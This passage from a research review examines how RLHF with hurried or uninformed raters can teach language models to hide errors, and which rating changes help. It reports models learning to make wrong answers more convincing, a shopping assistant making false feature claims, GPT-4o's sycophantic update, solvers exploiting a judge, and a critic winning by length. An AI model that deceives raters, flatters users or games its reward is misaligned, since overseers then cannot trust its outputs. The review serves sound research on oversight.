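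Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models for correct output, checked against the answer key and the full set of tests. Correctness then improved, and acceptance of wrong output rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The comparison is less clear for the reading task, because the correctness reward did not encourage good arguments. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and readers often said they were unsure.

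### What was wrong with the training?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But they argue that, because of what they consider major bugs, the experiment provides little evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF has that effect.

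In both reading experiments, the reward model scored answers without seeing the passage they were about. It couldn't recognize a right answer or tell a real quotation from an invented one, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model didn't see the whole passage during training either, because the code cut the text off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 89% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the language model could seldom work out the right answer.

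When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues published already chose B for 88.5% of questions. A model that always picks the same letter has learned nothing about which answer is right, but it can still learn to argue for whichever answer it gives.

The programming experiment had milder problems. The experiment's code cut roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions short and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit favours dense code, which could be one reason the programs became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of its effect.

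Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters in a hurry can't check a long text either. They also said they had never instructed or trained the models to deceive, and that many developers with limited computing power cut off long texts.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the reward model, though exaggerated, since a rater with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quotation. But raters' lack of time doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the language model, which then had to answer questions about text it hadn't received. Some shortening was unavoidable, because Llama 2 can handle only 4,096 tokens, but the code kept less than an eighth of that.

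Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also lists the language model's inputs without it, so readers could hardly have worked out what each model received.

The task may have been less hopeless than the critique suggests, because rewarding correctness directly did improve the reading model's answers. If that training used the same shortened passages, the model could still learn something about which answers were right.

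### What happened with the full passages?

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used Arena votes. They gave the full passages to both the language model and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that can handle longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

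Chandna and colleagues then removed the full passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the result didn't meet their definition of reward hacking. They blame the original effect entirely on the missing text, but removing the text again did not bring the effect back, so the new model or the new instructions must have made a difference too. Their definition is also stricter than it needs to be, because Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people accepted more answers although accuracy hardly changed.

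A bigger limitation is that nobody showed the new answers to human raters. The rerun shows that RLHF can make a model more accurate when it has the information it needs, but not whether people would catch the remaining wrong answers as often as before. A model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong.

Suppose people's acceptance of wrong answers had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment. Before RLHF, 51% of the answers were wrong, so people would have accepted a wrong answer about 24% of the time. After RLHF, 28% were wrong, so they would have accepted one about 20% of the time. People would have been misled slightly less often overall, even though the remaining errors would have been much harder to catch.

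### Claims that customers can't check

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also compared models before and after training, but with simulated ratings. Small Llama models acted as shopping assistants, and a larger Llama model played a customer who had to ask about product features it could not see. The larger model rated the assistant before learning whether the product was suitable. As training went on, these ratings rose while the real value of the purchases fell.

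The researchers then tested a trained assistant on real people. Immediately after deciding whether to buy, people rated the assistant 3.74 out of 5 on average. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the average fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues measured what such an assistant said about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

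| What the assistant had been told | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the assistant had no information about the feature, it said so 62.3% of the time before RLHF but only 9.7% of the time afterwards. This is consistent with the incentive calculation in the previous section, where disclosure lowers ratings most when raters can't see the error. When the researchers tested the assistant's beliefs with multiple-choice questions, its claims matched its answers less closely than before RLHF, so it doesn't seem to have become confused about the products.

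This failure differs from the one in the reading experiments because the assistant made many more false claims, all about things the customer had no way to check, rather than disguising errors it was already making. The results show what can happen when ratings come before the consequences are known. They are weaker evidence of what human raters would notice, because a language model supplied the training ratings.

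### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

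Ratings also helped the update get released. The small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly wrong with the model's behaviour, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Its release process included no test for sycophancy.

The episode shows that people rating single responses can miss a fault that becomes obvious across many conversations, because they may simply enjoy one flattering answer. But the fault was in the model's manner, and OpenAI did not report whether the update made factual errors more common or harder to notice. Sycophancy can involve errors that the user misses, but people evidently noticed the change in behaviour within days. OpenAI had also made several changes at once, so we don't know how much of the shift came from the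 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but they distinguish it from training on the judgments of paid raters. A thumbs-up usually means that the user liked the answer, while a developer can tell paid raters to check facts and give them time to do it. The GPT-4o episode is therefore better evidence about training on thumbs-up clicks than about training on paid raters' preference labels.

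### How strong is the evidence?

There is fairly good evidence that RLHF can make a small model's wrong answers more convincing to people in a hurry, if the reward can't distinguish true claims from false ones. The reading experiments found this effect in people. That result holds despite the bugs, but they change what it is evidence of, because the training left the model little to improve except its arguments.

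The evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models hide errors is weak. In the only rerun with full passages, the model became more accurate, and the rerun left out the human judgments needed to test whether errors became harder to catch. The programming result has held up better, but its reward came from two simple tests instead of ratings. Hosking and colleagues observed that Llama 2 sounded unusually assertive, which is consistent with hiding errors, but they compared different models, not one model before and after RLHF.

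It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to the models of 2026, which are far more capable than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in these experiments. Programs also now check much of the models' math and coding work during training. More capable models should make fewer errors, but they may also give more convincing arguments for the errors they still make.

A better test would compare successive versions of one model on the same questions. Experts with plenty of time would list every error, and ordinary raters would then mark the ones they noticed. If the errors raters notice became rarer while the ones they miss stayed as common, training would be reducing only the errors that raters notice. To show that training hides errors, researchers would have to find the same error in two versions, such as a 6-gram paracetamol limit, and show that raters caught it less often in the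 later one.

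## Which changes to the rating task reduce the effect?

Developers can change how raters score a response, help them find errors, or correct the ratings afterwards. For training, the most useful remedies lower the ratings of responses with hidden errors. If a remedy only weakens raters' reaction to visible errors, ratings become fairer, but correcting a hidden error, such as a 6-gram paracetamol limit, still does little to raise a response's rating. Many researchers have checked only whether a remedy improves the ratings, not whether it leads to a better model.

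### Separate scores

The simplest way to reduce spillover is to ask for a separate score on each criterion, so that a typo can lower the language score but not the accuracy score. Wu and Aji tried this on answers in which they had planted errors. Crowd raters, experts and GPT-4 compared the answers on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and GPT-4 received a separate request for each criterion.

When GPT-4 judged answers as a whole, it took off more points for bad grammar than for major factual errors. When it judged accuracy alone, it took off more than twice as many for the factual errors. The table shows how many Elo points each flawed version lost against the correct 100-word answer.

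| What was wrong | GPT-4, accuracy | GPT-4, language |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 80 | 81 |
| About three minor factual errors | 207 | 215 |
| About three major factual errors | 406 | 420 |
| Spelling mistakes | 61 | 364 |
| Bad grammar | 182 | 855 |
| Correct, but half as long | 42 | 216 |

Some spillover seems to remain. The answers with bad grammar scored 182 points lower for accuracy even though they contained no planted factual errors, and those with major factual errors scored 420 points lower for language. But the versions differed in more than their planted errors, so the ones with false facts may also have read worse. Wu and Aji's definition of language also includes tone and coherence.

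Even when raters scored accuracy separately, the crowd barely distinguished true answers from false ones. Among the 50-word answers, the correct one scored 963 for accuracy and the one with major errors scored 955, so the correct one should win only about 51 of 100 comparisons. A separate accuracy score doesn't help if the rater hasn't noticed the error. The experts' accuracy scores were close to their overall scores, which suggests they were already prioritizing facts.

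Wu and Aji tested only the ratings, not a model trained on them. Requesting each score separately also roughly halved the residual halo of Sunkavalli's AI judges, but nobody trained a model on those scores either. A developer who averages the separate scores into one reward would lose much of the benefit anyway.

### Marking each error

Professional translators often use a stricter method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater marks each faulty stretch of text and labels it with a category, such as grammar or mistranslation, and a severity. A major error significantly changes the meaning, while a minor one is noticeable but doesn't. The score is the sum of the penalties for these errors, so lower is better.

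*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two translations of a Chinese news report about tourism in Singapore. The first has a major error, calling the coronavirus epidemic the "new crown epidemic", and a minor one, beginning a sentence ungrammatically with "Return to". The second has three minor errors. A major error adds 5 points and a minor error adds 1, so the first translation scores 6 and the second scores 3. Lower scores are better, so the second wins despite having more errors.

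With these weights, the paracetamol answer would lose 1 point for "headahce" and 5 for the 6-gram limit. But raters can only mark errors they notice. If they notice the typo 80% of the time and the overdose 10% of the time, the average penalties are 0.8 and 0.5 points, so the typo still lowers the score more. The overdose would need more than eight times the typo's weight to have the larger average penalty.

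This method allows little spillover, because the list of warning symptoms loses points only if the rater marks an error in it. A bad impression could still lead raters to mark errors that don't exist, as may have happened with Hosking and colleagues' mismatched answers. Looking for listed errors may also give those errors more weight in any overall score the rater gives afterwards.

Song and colleagues compared three ways of rating translations. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked them in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two without marking anything. The same three people rated each translation in all three ways.

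| | One at a time | Side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked alike, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked alike, English to German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Time per translation | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |

Agreement was low throughout. The larger gain from showing raters two translations together was in consistency. When both translations contained the same error, raters were much more likely to mark it the same way than when they saw the translations separately. They also found more accuracy errors in the Chinese-to-English translations. The rankings of the translation systems remained stable, so a developer who only wants a ranking could save time by asking raters to choose between translations.

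These translators could check every sentence against the original text, though. Someone rating an answer about paracetamol usually has nothing comparable on the screen.

### Training on marked errors

Ordinary RLHF gives the model one reward for the whole response. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) rewarded each part of an answer separately in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Raters marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. A separate reward model then learned to predict each kind of mark.

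The reward at each token t was

r_t = Σ_k w_k R_k(t) − β log(π_new/π_start)

Here R_k(t) is reward model k's score for the phrase or sentence that ends at that token, or zero if none ends there. The relevance and accuracy models give +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The completeness model gives one score at the end of the answer. The weights w_k were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

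If the sentence about the paracetamol limit is wrong, it receives −0.5 for accuracy, while a correct sentence about warning symptoms still receives +0.5. The model therefore learns which sentence to change. A visible error lowers the reward for the other sentences only if it leads raters to mark them as wrong too.

Marking errors took raters about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers. Human evaluators found fewer factual errors in answers from the model trained on the marks than in answers from one trained on preference labels. They also preferred the first model's answers overall in 30.5% of 200 cases and the second's in 24.5%, though a difference this small could be chance.

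This is evidence from a trained model that local labels can increase the penalty for factual errors. But the raters had the relevant passages in front of them, which made the errors much easier to find. Both models were also small and date from 2023.

The choice of weights can undo the benefit. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the accuracy model classified as error-free fell from 86% to 76%. Penalizing irrelevance more heavily, which is fairly easy to see, therefore seems to have increased factual errors. Removing the relevance reward made answers about three quarters longer, with a lot of material copied from the passages.

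*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) later adapted the method by turning MQM-style severities into a reward for each token, but an automatic metric, rather than a person, marks the errors.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four people marked passages they liked or disliked and said why. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had written the responses, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each new version became the preferred response in a pair with the version before it. Because each pair differs by one local change, the label shows much more clearly what the rater objected to.

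Marking a pair of responses took 455 seconds on average, 9% longer than just choosing between them. When people compared the trained models' answers, the model trained on these rewrites scored 1634 Elo points and the model trained on ordinary choices scored 1465. At those ratings, the first model should win about 73 of 100 comparisons, but the uncertainty is large, and the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 247 points.

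The raters agreed little on which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed about the faults, since nobody had to mark every one. But an error that raters overlook could survive every step, because the model gets no instruction to rewrite it and the final test measured people's preferences rather than the number of factual errors.

### More time and better raters

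More time should help raters find hidden errors, especially if they also have the right training. The hurried crowd raters in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most factual errors. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) used 14 faculty members and graduate students, who practised first and then spent about six minutes on each response.

On a sample of 210 cases, these experts averaged an F1 score of 95.7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of faulty responses they caught with the share of the responses they flagged that were in fact faulty. The experts did far better than the crowd, but they judged different responses, on tasks chosen to have objective answers. The researchers present the score as evidence that people can agree on these labels, which is easier than finding errors that nobody has yet identified.

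Expertise may matter more than time. Wu and Aji's experts penalized major factual errors much more heavily than the crowd raters did, yet they spent only about two minutes on each comparison. Experts are expensive, so these experts judged only a small sample of the pairs.

Financial incentives alone may not make raters more careful. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people checking labels suggested by an AI and found that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Seeing three errors at the start also hardly made people more suspicious later.

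Even experienced people with plenty of time miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors from OpenAI's usual pool to review programs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than ChatGPT did.

### AI help for raters

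McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques that point out errors. To create the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and described them, so the researchers knew which bugs a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than either people or ChatGPT. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", and most of that data was unrelated to programming.

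A critique like this could reveal an error the rater would have missed, and so lower the response's rating. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead raters to mark down a sound answer. Longer critiques identified more real problems but also included more false ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The study evaluated the critiques but did not test whether ratings made with their help would produce a better chatbot.

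*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that fact-checking was more accurate when an AI and human raters divided the work than when either did all of it. On 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models, the AI was correct 87.7% of the time and the majority verdict of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were correct 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

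Jain and colleagues then tried different kinds of help on these difficult sentences. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw search results and quotations the AI had selected. No other kind of help significantly improved accuracy. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. Showing them two AI reports with arguments for opposite verdicts didn't help at all.

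The best version, in which several raters saw the evidence for each difficult sentence, brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. But in a later round, the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. By then, raters from the same pool averaged 82.7% across all the sentences without help, up from 75.1% in the first round.

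*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a more worrying pattern in 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons. Others worked with Gemini, which split each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

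| Majority of three raters was right | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, Sonnet's help | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions, Gemini's help | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because raters with help did better on questions the AI got right and much worse on those it got wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the difference. If it did, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the decline on questions the AI got wrong. If an assistant has the same blind spots as the model being trained, raters who use it could penalize the errors the two share even less than before.

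### Training with a critic

In the studies above, people received help from an AI that was not rewarded based on their verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a Gemini model to play both a solver, which answered a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model judged each exchange eight times. If it sided with the solver six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

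Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth as before, and the solver's accuracy held up through further training. At its peak, accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards. The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between training without a critic and training with the answer key.

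This is direct evidence that a critic can increase the penalty for hidden errors during training, though it comes from mathematics, with an AI judge instead of people. Jain and colleagues' human raters did not benefit from opposing AI reports, but the AI that wrote those reports had not been trained to win a debate.

Misleading the judge can also help the critic win. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, apparently because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a careful argument. With human raters, a critic might point out a harmless typo and so lower their opinion of the rest of the response. Kenton and colleagues' judge decided only whether the final answer was correct, which leaves less scope for that tactic.

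### Ratings after the consequences

A rater who can't detect an error might still recognize its consequences. Liang and colleagues used this idea to retrain the shopping assistant that had learned to make false claims about products. This time, before rating the assistant, the simulated customer learned whether the product it had chosen met its requirement. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

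A study with 200 people compared the two trained assistants. The value of a decision was 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought lacked the required feature. If the product was suitable, the value was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before people learned the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
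| Rating after they learned it (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two assistants apart when they rated them immediately, but one led to far better decisions. This remedy has some of the best evidence of increasing the penalty for hidden errors, because real people used the trained models. The retrained assistant also made fewer factual errors on tests unrelated to shopping.

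However, the training ratings were simulated, and the simulation had a table of every product's true features. Someone who follows wrong medical advice may not discover the harm for years, and a developer can't ethically wait to find out. Simulating the outcome avoids that problem but requires a simulator with accurate information about the relevant facts. If the simulator treats 6 grams of paracetamol a day as safe, its simulated patient will be fine and the wrong answer will get a good rating.

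Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator still helps because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant says, so the assistant can't improve its rating by making the rater too optimistic. This removes an incentive to mislead, but it doesn't correct an error that the assistant and the simulator share.

### Correcting for harsh raters

Developers can also adjust ratings after collecting them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did this for the news summaries with a many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing and the same type of model that Sunkavalli used to measure residual halo. Their version is

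log(P_nijk/P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

As in Sunkavalli's formula, θ_n is the quality of the text and δ_i is the difficulty of the criterion, but here ρ_j is the severity of rater j. The difficulty of reaching each score, τ_jk, can also differ between raters, which helps identify those who rarely use the ends of the scale.

Suppose θ is 1 and both δ and τ are 0. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has log-odds of 1.5 and picks the higher of the two scores 82% of the time. A severe rater with a severity of +0.5 has log-odds of 0.5 and picks it 62% of the time. The model uses many such scores to estimate the quality that both raters were judging. This requires no extra work from the raters if enough of them score the same texts.

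In the raw scores, the AI summaries that scored highest came from a model called T5, followed by those from a model trained on human-written summaries of similar articles. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters had scored one of these two models.

The new ranking may be wrong. Most raters scored summaries from all 19 sources for each article they saw, so a rater who was equally harsh to every source should have lowered all the scores by about the same amount. But the researchers fitted the statistical model to each source separately, which let a rater's estimated severity vary between sources. The correction could therefore adjust for a rater's justified low scores for one source as if they were harshness. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

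Even a perfect correction for rater severity would not remove the halo effect, because it adjusts for a rater's general harshness, not for harshness triggered by an error. If all the raters mark down the accuracy of the misspelt paracetamol answer, the statistical model will produce a lower estimate of the answer's quality. The model also assumes that the scores on all four criteria reflect a single underlying quality, so a halo that makes them rise and fall together can look like a good fit. It also cannot detect an error that every rater missed.

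### Giving doubtful comparisons less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct individual preference labels. They add a weight w to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−w(r_A − r_B)))

If w is 0, the predicted probability is 50% whatever the scores, so the label can't influence the reward model. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a bias explains the rater's choice, and the weight is

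w = 1/(1 + exp(−k(c − D)))

Here c is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With c = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice the judge considers 90% likely to be biased gets a weight of 0.02, and one it considers 10% likely to be biased gets 0.98.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger known biases, using simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. The model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.7% after training on these raters' labels with fixed weights, and 67.6% after training with adjusted weights.

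The improvement depended on whether the AI judge could recognize the bias. For the 21 types of bias it identified more than 85% of the time, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The test also used multiple-choice questions with artificial labels, so the results don't show how well a judge could spot a horn effect in someone's rating of a long answer. A rater who prefers the clean paracetamol answer to the misspelt copy has chosen correctly, even if the spillover penalty is large.

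The method could in principle increase the penalty for hidden errors. In the earlier example, 45 of 100 raters choose the copy with the 6-gram limit over the sound answer. If the AI judge gave those 45 labels almost no weight, nearly all the remaining evidence would count against the wrong dose. But to identify those labels as mistakes, the judge would have to detect that the limit should be 4 grams, in which case it could simply flag the error for the raters.
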